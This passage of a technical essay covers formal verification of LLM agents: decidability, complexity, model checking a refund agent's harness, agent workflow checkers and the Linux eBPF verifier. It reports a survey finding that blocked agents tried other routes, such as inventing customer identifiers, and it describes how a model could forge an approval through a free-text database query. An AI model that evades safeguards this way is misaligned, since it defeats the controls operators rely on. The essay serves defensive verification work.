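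The formula is almost no use when an agent can do great damage in one action. If the agent can delete the only copy of a database, reducing its budget from 100 steps to one does not protect the database. The formula is also little use when a single step can start something outside the budget. For example, the agent might schedule a job, take out a monthly subscription or send instructions to another company's agent. The run ends on time, but its effects continue, and nobody can assign a value to h.

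An operator can remove such commands, require a person's approval for them or limit how long their effects last. For example, if the agent can rent only servers that shut down after an hour, the rent is capped. A program on one of those servers could still do other damage during that hour.

### The argument for AI systems that always halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should build AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. It assumes that someone has already written the intended behavior as a judge, a program that takes an input and the model's output and returns yes or no. A model is aligned if the judge returns yes for every input.

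Suppose a verifier could correctly decide whether any model is aligned. One could then build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier labels the model aligned, the model produces an output that the judge rejects. If the verifier labels it misaligned, the model produces only approved outputs. So no verifier can be right about every model, which is Rice's theorem applied to AI. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties and ensure that the whole always halts, which in their view makes alignment and other properties decidable.

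That last claim needs a stronger condition than halting. Consider an agent that receives a number n, simulates a certain Turing machine for n steps and pays a refund if the machine has halted by then. The agent stops for every n. But it pays a refund for some n exactly when the Turing machine eventually halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every machine. The question becomes decidable if the agent has a fixed step limit and each step has finitely many possible outcomes, because only finitely many runs are possible. The paper's examples meet this condition. They include a neural network with an input of L bits, which a checker can test on all 2^L inputs, and an agent loop with a global step counter.

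Many proofs also don't require the agent to halt. If the harness pays a refund only after a member of staff has approved it, an engineer can prove from the harness's code that no unapproved refund occurs, even if the agent runs forever. Melo and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, a filter that passes each output to the judge and replaces any rejected output with one that the judge accepts. They apply it to models that halt, since a judge can't examine an output that never arrives. But an agent acts at every step, so the harness can check each command before carrying it out, which requires each model call to finish but not the whole loop.

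The filter needs an acceptable replacement for every situation, and doing nothing may not be acceptable when an agent has already moved half of a customer's records to a new system. The judge also has to take earlier actions into account. A judge that approves any refund under $50 would approve ten in a row, and Melo and colleagues warn that a judge of single outputs gives no guarantee about a loop. They consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty.

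They also respond to the objection that every real computer is finite and therefore decidable in theory. They point out that checking one computer would require a much larger computer and that the work would be intractable. They suggest designing systems so that an exhaustive check takes about 2^80 steps, not 2^1,000,000. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need two weeks for 2^80. But 80 bits of memory, enough for only four tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, already have 2^80 possible contents. Few useful agents could meet this target unless the analyst first merged most of their configurations.

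Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, and they call decidability a starting point. For instance, the refund agent always stops but can still pay an unapproved refund if the harness has no approval rule.

### Predicting a run without running it

The model that does the opposite of what its verifier predicts has to run the verifier first. If the verifier needs more steps than the model is allowed, the harness stops the model before the prediction is ready. A verifier with more time than the agent can therefore predict every agent's behavior correctly by simulating each one up to its step limit.

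A general method cannot be much faster than that. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, using much the same contradiction:

1. Suppose a predictor could tell, for every program, what the program will answer within T steps, and needed only about √T steps to do so.
2. Write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then gives the opposite answer.
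3. This program finishes in slightly more than √T steps, well within its limit of T, so the predictor should have been right about it. But the program has just made the prediction wrong.

By the modern form of the time hierarchy theorem, for any ordinary time limit t(n) on inputs of length n, some problem can be solved within t(n) steps but not in time that grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). So a general method for predicting what a deterministic loop will do on known inputs takes nearly as long as running the loop.

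The theorem still allows shortcuts for particular programs, or for particular questions about them, such as the refund agent's 440 records.

### The complexity of checking every run

An analyst rarely knows the inputs in advance, so they have to consider every choice the model might make and every result the tools might return. Computer scientists classify such questions by how the worst-case time or memory needed to answer them grows with n, the length of the question's description. Here, the description is the program and its limit.

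- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which means at most a fixed power of n, such as n².
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a list of choices and results that leads to a forbidden action proves that the agent can reach it.
- PSPACE allows polynomial memory and any amount of time.
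- EXPTIME allows exponential time, such as 2^n or 2^(n²).
- NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, with proofs that may be exponentially long.
- EXPSPACE allows exponential memory.

Each class contains all the ones before it. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in the class.

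How hard it is to prove more also depends on how the description states the limit. A limit of one million takes a million strokes in unary but only 20 digits in binary. Adding one binary digit can double the length of the runs, so the work grows much faster relative to the description's length than it does in unary.

The next table classifies the question of whether a program can reach a forbidden configuration within a given limit.

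| Limit | Every input known | Choices and results open |
|---|---|---|
| T steps, in unary | P-complete | NP-complete |
| T steps, in binary | EXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| m bits of memory, in unary | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| m bits of memory, in binary | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

The time hierarchy theorem implies that P and EXPTIME are different, so no polynomial-time method can exist for any of the binary rows. Most researchers expect the same for the NP-complete and PSPACE-complete entries, but nobody has proved it.

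A program with m bits of memory can have 2^m configurations, but checking whether it can reach a given one is still in PSPACE. In 1970, Walter Savitch showed how to do this without storing them all. To check whether a run can get from configuration A to configuration B in at most 2^k steps, the algorithm tries every configuration C as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether a run can get from A to C, and then from C to B, in at most half as many steps each. It checks both halves the same way, and the second check reuses the first's memory. With 1,000 bits, this takes at most about 1,000 levels of a few thousand bits each, or less than a megabyte in total. The method doesn't save time, because every level may have to try 2^1,000 halfway points.

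These classes describe the worst case for questions about a program given as a few lines of code. Such questions can be hard because a short program can have an enormous map of configurations. If the analyst already has the complete map, as with the 440 records, the time needed to answer grows only in proportion to the number of moves on the map.

### Limiting the number of facts instead of their size

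A finite number of configurations is sufficient for decidability but not always necessary. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) studies systems that can encounter infinitely many objects over time but hold only a limited number of facts at any moment. An action theory is a set of logical rules stating when each action is possible and which facts it changes.

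In one example, a robot manages a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage locations. New items keep arriving, and the robot stores them and later ships them out. The total number of items has no limit, but each location holds at most one item, so the theory never has to record more than k + 1 positions at once.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check a wide range of properties of such theories over time, including properties of infinite runs. The algorithm merges situations that differ only in the names of the objects. For example, the robot has the same options whether item 17 or item 90,412 is at the dock, if everything else is equal. The finished map needs at most twice as many names as the number of objects that the facts can mention at once, plus the largest number of objects that one action involves. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so checking can still take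 exponential time.

They also show how to turn any action theory into a bounded one by blocking each action that would exceed the limit. For example, a phone with room for a fixed number of photos can't take another once it is full until the user deletes one. They advise designers to include actions that remove facts, because otherwise the system can reach a dead end.

An agent's harness therefore doesn't always need a cap on the size of each stored item. The shop's order numbers can be any length if the harness's rules only compare them for equality. But this result doesn't cover the language model, which receives an order number as text and may respond differently to different numbers.

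### Verifying the transformer itself

The analysis so far has assumed that the model could choose any command. Proving that a particular model never issues a refund after reading a refusal requires analyzing the transformer itself. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the simplest version of this problem. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text and gives one verdict. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether the encoder accepts at least one text.

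Many safety questions reduce to this one. Suppose a classifier should accept a document only if every key is followed by a valid value. The analyst can search for a document that breaks this rule but that the classifier still accepts. If none exists, the classifier satisfies the rule.

Sälzer and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on the limits:

| Type of encoder | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
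| A common theoretical design without limits on text length or precision | Undecidable |
| The same design, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Text of at most n symbols, n in unary | NP-complete |
| Text of at most n symbols, n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, with a repeating code for positions | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, with any code for positions | Decidable, at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME |

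Deployed models use fixed-width arithmetic (they store each number in a fixed number of bits), and their context windows limit the length of the text. Either limit is enough to make the problem decidable. The methods engineers have used on transformers so far are incomplete, so they sometimes give no answer, and these results do not directly apply to those methods.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved even higher complexity for a different type of transformer, in which each attention operation selects exactly one position in the text. Deciding whether such a transformer rejects every text (emptiness) is EXPSPACE-complete, even at fixed precision. So is deciding whether two of them accept exactly the same texts (equivalence), which one might want to check after an update. Emptiness remains that hard when every layer can attend only to earlier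 positions, as in models that generate text. But a small design change can make it easier. If these layers also always select the first of several equally good positions, emptiness is in NEXPTIME.

Proving more is hard because a small transformer can be equivalent to an enormous finite automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a series of transformers, numbered by n, whose size grows only as a power of n. They prove that any automaton that accepts the same texts as the nth transformer needs at least about 2^(2^n) states, which is 65,536 for n = 4, 4.3 billion for n = 5, and about 10^308 for n = 10.

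The transformer does this by checking a text that must list every value of a 2^n-bit counter, one value per row, with each bit labeled by an address that gives its column. It compares each bit with its neighbor and with the most recent bit that has the same address, which is in the row above. If every bit is consistent with both, the whole count is correct. Attention makes the second comparison easy because it can find the earlier bit directly by its address. The shortest text that passes has at least 2^(2^n) rows. An automaton that accepts any text must accept one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton that accepts the same texts as the transformer needs at least 2^(2^n) states.

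Schuurmans pointed out that a model with a limited window is equivalent to a finite automaton, but the EXPSPACE result suggests that building the automaton and checking it is not a practical general method. However, that result concerns texts of any length. At n = 5, the shortest accepted text already has more than four billion rows, far more than fits into a million-token window. The bounded cases in the table are therefore more relevant to deployed models. They are still hard, and nobody has a complete method that works on a model the size of a deployed one.

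### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many tools check a step-limited system by translating the question into a logical formula. For example, the refund agent's record fits into 9 bits, so eleven copies, one for the start and one after each step, take 99 true-or-false variables. Another 50 can represent the ten command-result pairs. The tool then looks for values that make the formula true. Any such values would describe a run with an unapproved refund.

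Finding such values is the satisfiability problem for logical formulas, or SAT. In the standard form, 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n attempts. Faster algorithms existed, but until October 2026 all of them still took exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that this was unavoidable. In the form given by *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), even with an extra factor polynomial in the formula's length.

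In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis with algorithms whose running time is below 2^(cn) for every positive constant c, once n is large enough. A computer checked OpenAI's proof in the proof language Lean. The checked version proves a slightly weaker limit on running time than the paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but it still refutes the hypothesis.

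Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to argue that many other problems need exponential time. A result of the form "unless the hypothesis fails, checking T steps takes exponential time in T" is no longer informative to an operator. Its conclusion may still be true, but it has to be derived from a different assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* rebuilds such results on an assumption which implies, for example, that finding k mutually connected points in a network remains hard even when k is small. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990 and which is roughly that no algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, because they are only slightly faster than exponential.

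Some problems benefit from the faster algorithms because they translate into 3-SAT without many extra variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every connection in a network. If the chosen points must also be connected to each other, the natural translation needs about n log n variables, and the improvement disappears. The same could happen with a formula for an agent if the translation adds variables faster than the agent grows.

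Nothing changes yet for practical checking. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates how large a formula must be before an algorithm of this type beats the best earlier ones. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is about 2^6,000 variables, however well one tunes the algorithm. The refund agent's formula has 149 variables, plus some helper variables. Even a full million-token context needs only about 18 million bits, or 2^24. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected almost no one to see immediate consequences, though Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, thought much more efficient ways of computing were possible.

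Results that don't rely on the hypothesis still stand, including the undecidability theorems, the time hierarchy theorem and the completeness results in the tables above. P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithms are faster than exponential but far from polynomial.

### Measured results for small neural agents

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) measures how long checks take on actual agents, which worst-case theorems do not establish. The agents are small recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The proofs cover the network itself and everything its uncertain environment might do. The paper also shows that properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable for such agents, while properties over unlimited time are undecidable in general.

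Their method first tries a quick estimate. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every quantity after one step, uses these to calculate the limits after the next, and so on. The true values always lie within these limits, but the limits can be much too wide. In one small example, the upper limit on a network's output rises to 1, 2 and then 3 over three steps, although the output is always 0. This happens because the estimate combines the highest value of one quantity with the lowest of another, even though both depend on the same inputs and can't take those values together. If the estimate doesn't settle the question, the method describes all the steps exactly as equations, inequalities and yes-or-no choices, and passes them to a solver. The estimate still helps by ruling out some of these choices in advance.

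The main speed test used a simulated moon lander in changing wind. Its network had two recurrent layers of 32 units each, with about 3,400 weights in total. The researchers checked whether the lander's tilt was guaranteed to be below a given angle after a given number of steps. On a 16-core workstation, they compared their method with an earlier one by Akintunde and colleagues and another by Hosseini and Lomuscio. The times below are in seconds, for a tilt limit of 6 degrees.

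| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

In this comparison, the 2019 method by Akintunde and colleagues could handle only five steps within the time limit of 10,000 seconds, while the new method checked ten in under seven minutes. But from the sixth step on, each step multiplied the new method's time by about 1.5. If that rate continued, 50 steps would take more than a century. In another test, which went up to nine steps and used two or four agents whose networks had two layers of 8 units, the time also grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

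A proof doesn't always require a short horizon. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever. They found a set of safe situations that contains the start and that no step can leave, the same idea that settled most of the five-state busy beaver machines. A network with the same 32 units in a single layer was much harder to check. The proof applies to a simplified version of the physics that replaces curves with straight segments.

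Flan-U-PaLM, the model in Schuurmans's first construction, has 540 billion parameters, about 160 million times as many as the lander's network. Exact methods of this kind have not come close to handling a network that large. An analyst can avoid analyzing the model by assuming it may choose any command, as in the refund agent's 440 records, but then the harness's rules alone must guarantee the property.

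## Model checking a simplified version of the agent

An analyst can simplify an agent by assuming that the language model may choose any command. The simplified system is much smaller, consisting of the harness, the tools' possible results and a few facts about the task. An algorithm can often check all of its runs, a technique called model checking. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France invented model checking independently in the early 1980s, and engineers have since used it on computer chips, network protocols and device drivers. They usually call the smaller system a model, but "abstraction" is clearer when the real system already contains a language model.

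### Checking the refund agent

The procedure has five stages:

1. Choose a property, such as "the shop never pays a refund that no member of staff has approved".
2. Keep only the facts that the property depends on, and write down how each command and result changes them.
3. Allow the language model any command that the harness permits, and allow the tools any result they can return.
4. From every possible start, follow all the moves and note where they lead, until nothing new turns up.
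5. If a move breaks the property, trace the path back to the start. If no move does, the property holds in every run.

The path from stage 5 is called a counterexample, and it often shows the operator what to fix.

The refund agent's record has 440 possible values, which combine the order's status, whether staff have approved a refund, the refund's size band and the number of steps taken. Suppose "refunded" is one of the four statuses and no run starts with an approval. The algorithm then begins with 20 records, one for each combination of status and size band, and reaches 420. It can't reach the other 20 because they would need an approval before the first step. Of the 420 records, 380 have steps left, and each of these has 20 possible command-result pairs. That makes 7,600 moves, under the general limit of 8,000, and a laptop can follow them all in well under a second.

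If the harness simply carries out every command, the property fails in one step, because the model can start with a refund.

Now suppose the harness has a guard, a rule that it checks before carrying out a command. The harness pays a refund only if the approval field is "yes", and only a "granted" result from the approval command can set the field to "yes". The algorithm checks the same 420 records and finds no move that pays an unapproved refund. The property therefore holds for every language model, prompt and message an attacker might send, provided that the harness does what the abstraction describes. An engineer has to confirm that separately, because the algorithm examines only the abstraction.

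This proof depends on the guard, not the step budget. Without the step counter, the record can take only 40 values, and checking those gives the same answer for runs of any length. The budget only limits how many refunds a run can contain. Ten steps allow at most ten refunds without the guard and nine with it, because at least one step has to obtain an approval.

The property as worded allows nine refunds on one approval, which the shop probably did not intend. A stricter property, "the shop never refunds an order twice", fails after three steps, in which the agent obtains an approval, pays the refund and pays it again. If the harness clears the approval after each refund, the agent can still issue five refunds in ten steps, each with its own approval. If the harness also rejects refunds on orders whose status is "refunded", only one refund is possible.

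A harness that rejected every command would satisfy both properties, so the analyst should also check that the agent can still reach an approved refund, which takes two steps in the refund agent. This check shows that the agent can do its job, but not that it will. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with two models on customer-service tasks. Safeguards blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguards blocked one route, the agents tried others, for example by inventing customer identifiers. Nobody has replicated these figures. One possible remedy is to steer the model towards a permitted command instead of only blocking the forbidden one. Another system in the survey does this, and with GPT-5 it raised compliance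 with the rules from 83.7 to 100 percent and task success from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

### Explicit, symbolic and bounded checking

The check above is explicit, meaning the algorithm stores each record separately. Explicit checking works well for thousands or millions of records, but not for the 3 × 10^26 joint records of ten refund agents that share a daily limit.

Symbolic checking stores a condition that describes a whole set of records. The 420 reachable records, for example, are exactly those that satisfy "there is no approval, or at least one step has passed". The same condition would describe the reachable records if the refund had a million size bands instead of five. The algorithm starts with a condition for the starting records, extends it to include everything reachable in one more step, and repeats this until the condition stops changing. Many tools store the conditions as binary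 decision diagrams, which are compressed tables of yes-or-no decisions. In 1990, Jerry Burch, Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues used them to check systems with more than 10^20 states. But the compression depends on regularity, and for some systems the diagrams grow about as fast as the list of states would.

Bounded checking examines only runs of up to k steps. A tool translates these runs into a logical formula, which has 149 variables for the refund agent, and passes it to a solver. Armin Biere and colleagues introduced this method in 1999. It is good at finding counterexamples because the solver doesn't have to build the full set of reachable states. If the solver finds none, the result covers only the first k steps.

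For an agent with a hard limit of T steps, a bounded check with k = T covers every run. A much smaller k is often enough. A number k is a completeness threshold if any system with no violation within k steps has none at all. For a reachability question, one such threshold is the shortest-path distance from the start to the furthest record, plus one step for the forbidden move.

Suppose the model of the refund agent leaves out the step counter, and only a refund can change the order's status during a run. From any given order, the agent can then get to every reachable record within two steps, one for the approval and one for the refund. If the agent can make a forbidden move at all, it can do so by the third step, so a three-step check covers runs of any length. With the counter included, the furthest record is ten steps away, but only because the counter takes ten steps to reach 10. An analyst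 should therefore leave the counter out unless the property being checked depends on it.

Finding the smallest threshold can be as hard as the original problem. The number of records is always a valid threshold, because a shortest path never visits the same record twice. That number is 40 for the refund agent without its counter, but for a complete agent it is the number of configurations, which is astronomically large. Properties such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" concern infinite runs, so they need a different kind of threshold.

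The verified systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies applied model checking to long tasks such as software repairs, where a plan may have hundreds of actions. The number of states in these studies grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The number of possible refund records grows far more slowly, by 40 for each extra step, so a budget of 500 steps would give only 20,040.

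### False alarms and refinement

An abstraction has to include a counterpart for every step the real agent could take. Then, if the abstraction has no violations, neither does the agent. The abstraction may also include steps the agent could never take, and these can cause false alarms.

Suppose the analyst records only the order's status and the number of steps, which gives 44 records. The guard reads the approval field, which these records omit, so the analysis must allow for both values. It then reports that the agent can pay an unapproved refund in its first step. This is a false alarm, because when the analyst replays the path in the actual harness, the harness rejects the refund as unapproved.

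The replay also shows that the missing fact is approval. With an approval field added, there are 88 records, and the algorithm finds no violation. Checking this property doesn't require the size of the refund, the order's status or the step counter, so two records, "approved" and "not approved", are enough.

In 2000, Clarke, Orna Grumberg and colleagues turned this into an automatic procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A tool starts by checking a coarse abstraction. If it finds a counterexample, it tests whether the real program can follow the same path. If the program can, the tool reports an error. Otherwise, the tool adds a fact that rules out the path and checks again. Microsoft used this approach to find faults in Windows device drivers.

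Refinement works less well when the missing fact concerns the language model. Suppose the harness has no guard, but the prompt instructs the model to request approval before every refund. The check finds an unapproved refund in one step, and replay confirms that the harness would pay it. The model might never issue that command, but proving this would require analyzing the transformer, because no fact about the order or the harness can settle it. The operator can add a guard, which makes the question irrelevant, or run tests to estimate how often the model skips the approval.

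### How free text breaks the simplification

The refund agent's commands have no free-text arguments, so a command's name determines what it can do. Suppose the shop adds a command that runs a database query written by the model. A query might look up a delivery date, but if approvals are stored in the same database, it might also add an approval. Even at 20 tokens, there are about 10^106 possible queries, too many to examine individually, so the abstraction has to allow every change the database permits. The check then finds a two-step counterexample in which the model forges an approval with a query and the refund command passes the guard, even though the guard still works as written.

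The simplest remedy is to run the queries under a database account that can only read orders. No query can then change the record, whatever its text, and the proof depends on the database's permissions as well as the guard. Another remedy is to replace the text with separate fields that the harness can check, such as an order number and an amount between $1 and $50.

When neither is possible, something has to sort the text into categories. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for European data-protection rules. The monitor turns an agent's messages and free-form arguments into a sequence of events, each labeled with the kind of data and the purpose of using it, and checks the rules against that sequence. The result is only as reliable as the labels, so if the labeling software misses a customer's address, the monitor will also miss any violation involving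 that address.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating an upper limit on the probability of a violation when detectors sometimes fail. The method doesn't assume that errors are independent, because detectors often fail on the same texts. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of messages that contain personal data. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one such message in 10,000. But if the same unusual wording defeats both, they will miss one in 100, and a safe limit has to allow for that. An attacker can also search for wording that defeats the detectors, so an error rate measured on ordinary messages may be too low.

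Free text can also cause harm without changing any fact in the record. If the model writes the request that staff read before approving a refund, it could describe a worn coat as faulty. Staff could then approve the refund, and the property would still hold because it doesn't cover whether the request was true.

### Tools for agent workflows

Writing an abstraction by hand takes time, and the result may not match the software. But many agent frameworks already describe an agent as a graph. Each node is a model call, a tool, a branch or a human review, and arrows show which node can come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph automatically from agents written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit. Describing an eight-node email workflow for SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, would take about 60 lines.

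Agentproof checks a workflow for problems such as dead ends, loops with no way out and missing human reviews. To test whether a sensitive tool always comes after a review, it deletes all the review nodes and checks whether the workflow can still reach the tool. It also translates rules about the order of events into small automata and explores every combination of a node and an automaton state, of which there were never more than 24 in the tests.

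The researchers tried Agentproof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects. In one, drafts of normal-priority emails never reached the step that sends them. Ten had no human review, although some arguably did not need it. In one workflow, the tool found a missing review that ten random runs had not revealed. On an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds. The results show that the tool can find such faults but don't measure how common they are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included typical faults on purpose.

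Agentproof assumes that a run can take every branch, so it may report paths that never occur. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. In LangGraph workflows, it recognizes a human review only if the node's name contains "human". It does not account for changes to the graph during a run or for what the model writes.

A check may also guarantee less than its name suggests. The review check confirms that every path to a tool goes through a reviewer, but not that the reviewer agreed. If a mistaken arrow led from "refused" to the refund, the workflow would still pass. The sample rule labeled "deploy approval" requires an approval after a deployment, not before it. As defined in the paper, its automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval, so a single unapproved deployment would pass.

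Errors like these are common when language models write the rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1 percent were grammatically valid, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 percent. If a rule doesn't mean what the operator intended, even a flawless check against it gives false assurance.

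Agentproof and the refund example both require a graph or a list of commands fixed in advance. Other tools learn their abstraction from an agent's behavior. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that observes an agent's inputs and outputs and turns them into events in a state model. According to Dantas and colleagues, the monitor learns a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with added choices, while the agent runs. An algorithm can use this model to calculate how likely a given outcome is. For the refund agent, such a monitor might estimate the chance that a run reaches its tenth step without an answer for the customer. But like the automata built from agent traces, the model reflects only behavior that has already occurred, so it can't rule out a first unapproved refund.

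*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, using a Markov chain learned from earlier runs. Dantas and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe behavior in simulated household agents by about 65 percent, while the agents still completed 80.4 percent of their tasks. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. The researchers tested it only in these two areas.

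*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean to check whether the steps of a workflow fit together. A language model first writes down what each step needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks whether earlier steps supply everything later ones need. In one rejected workflow, a step was supposed to verify a software repair using evidence from an earlier step, but it ran without access to the conversation containing that evidence.

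This proof assumes that whenever a step has what it needs, the model can produce the result the step is supposed to deliver, an assumption called LLMExec. The refund check instead assumes that the model may do anything the harness permits. Lean4Agent can therefore find workflows that would fail even with a competent model, but it does not protect against a model that makes mistakes or follows an attacker's instructions.

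Workflows that pass the check seem to perform better. The researchers sampled three workflows that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks, and ran them with five models. On 50 difficult software repairs, the success rate was 58.3 percent for workflows that passed and 43.5 percent for those that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the rates were 36.6 and 27.5 percent. Six workflows per benchmark is a small sample, but repairing one failing workflow also raised success rates. When the researchers gave its steps access to the conversation, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 52 to 62 percent and GLM-5's from 48 to 60 percent.

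The researchers also reviewed all 1,460 conditions that the language model had written for the 12 workflows. They found 36 errors, mostly conditions that were too lenient, and correcting them changed none of the verdicts. After a run, ordinary code can check 1,302 of the conditions. The other 158 concern the meaning of a text, such as whether the evidence for a repair is sufficient, so another language model has to judge them.

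### Linux's eBPF verifier

Linux has used a related method on a large scale since 2014. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash or freeze the whole machine, so a verifier checks every program before it runs. The verifier follows every possible path through the program and records facts about each value, such as that a counter is between 0 and 999.

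The verifier has its own budget. *Did you know?* (2023), an explainer on eBPF's size limits, says that the verifier originally stopped after examining 32,768 instructions, added up over all paths. The limit is now one million. The kernel rejects any program whose check exceeds the limit, even if the program is harmless. To save work, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches a situation it has already covered. Many programs need only a tiny part of the budget. *test verifier changes on cilium bpf programs* (2025) reports that the verifier examined 748 instructions in about 0.3 milliseconds to check one program from the networking software Cilium.

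Loops are harder to verify. According to eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, the verifier did not accept them until version 5.3 of the kernel. It now accepts ordinary loops but explores them one iteration at a time. A loop with 100 iterations and 20 instructions per iteration uses at least 2,000 instructions of the budget, and more if it has branches. Putting this loop inside another with 10,000 iterations brings the total to 20 million, far above the limit. Both loops end, but the verifier runs out of budget before it can confirm this.

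Linux's developers therefore added other kinds of loop. With an iterator, which hands the program one item at a time, the verifier needs to check only what happens when there are no more items and when there is another one. If processing another item leads back to a situation the verifier has already checked, so will processing any number of further items. This is why the refund check works without a step counter. The verifier's analysis does not show that the loop ends, so the verifier relies on the rule that an iterator must eventually run out of items.

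The kernel also has a helper function, `bpf_loop`, that repeats a piece of code up to 2^23, or about 8.4 million, times. The verifier doesn't check each pass, because the helper guarantees that the loop will end. But programs can nest these loops. Two levels allow about 7 × 10^13 passes, which take about 20 hours at one nanosecond per pass, and three levels would take about 19,000 years. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of this kind that passed verification and ran for 800 seconds. It also reports a calculation that a version with more nested loops, combined with calls from one eBPF program to another, could run for millions of years.

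They concluded that static checks need support from runtime limits, such as a timer that stops the program. They also pointed out that the verifier does not examine helper functions, which are ordinary kernel code. Among security fixes from 2021 and 2022, they counted 22 for verifier bugs and 18 for helper bugs. Agents have a similar weakness, because a proof about the harness doesn't cover what happens inside its tools.

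The developers are still working on how the verifier handles loops. In *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?*, Zingerman (December 2025) described its handling of value ranges in loops as too crude. He also reported that the verifier had recently gained an analysis of which values the rest of the program can still use. It can now ignore the other values when it compares two situations, much as an analyst leaves irrelevant facts out of a record.

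*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) proposed a way to check many loops without following every pass. If a counter runs from 0 to 999, the verifier assumes from the start that it could have any value in that range. After one pass, the verifier finds no new situations and stops, so it visits the loop twice instead of 1,000 times. Preliminary tests covered 6,705 programs, and the verifier examined more than 10,000 instructions in each of 382 of them. For 89 of those 382, the new method reduced the number of instructions examined by more than half, and by as much as 96 percent.

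But the new version also rejected 38 programs that the old one had accepted, and five of these now exceeded the one-million limit. The verifier can have difficulty when a loop changes a second value irregularly. It can no longer determine on which pass the loop ends, so it may have to examine 1,000 endings, one for each possible second value. It could instead assume that the second value might be anything, which would make the check fast but could cause it to reject harmless programs. A coarse record for the refund agent involves the same trade-off. Zingerman presented the work as unfinished, with both problems still under investigation.

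### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, does not need to analyze programs in advance to guarantee that they stop. Running a program uses a resource called gas, and the sender of each transaction limits how much it can use. If the gas runs out, the network cancels the transaction's changes but keeps the fee. Most agent harnesses cannot undo all of an agent's actions in this way, because some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

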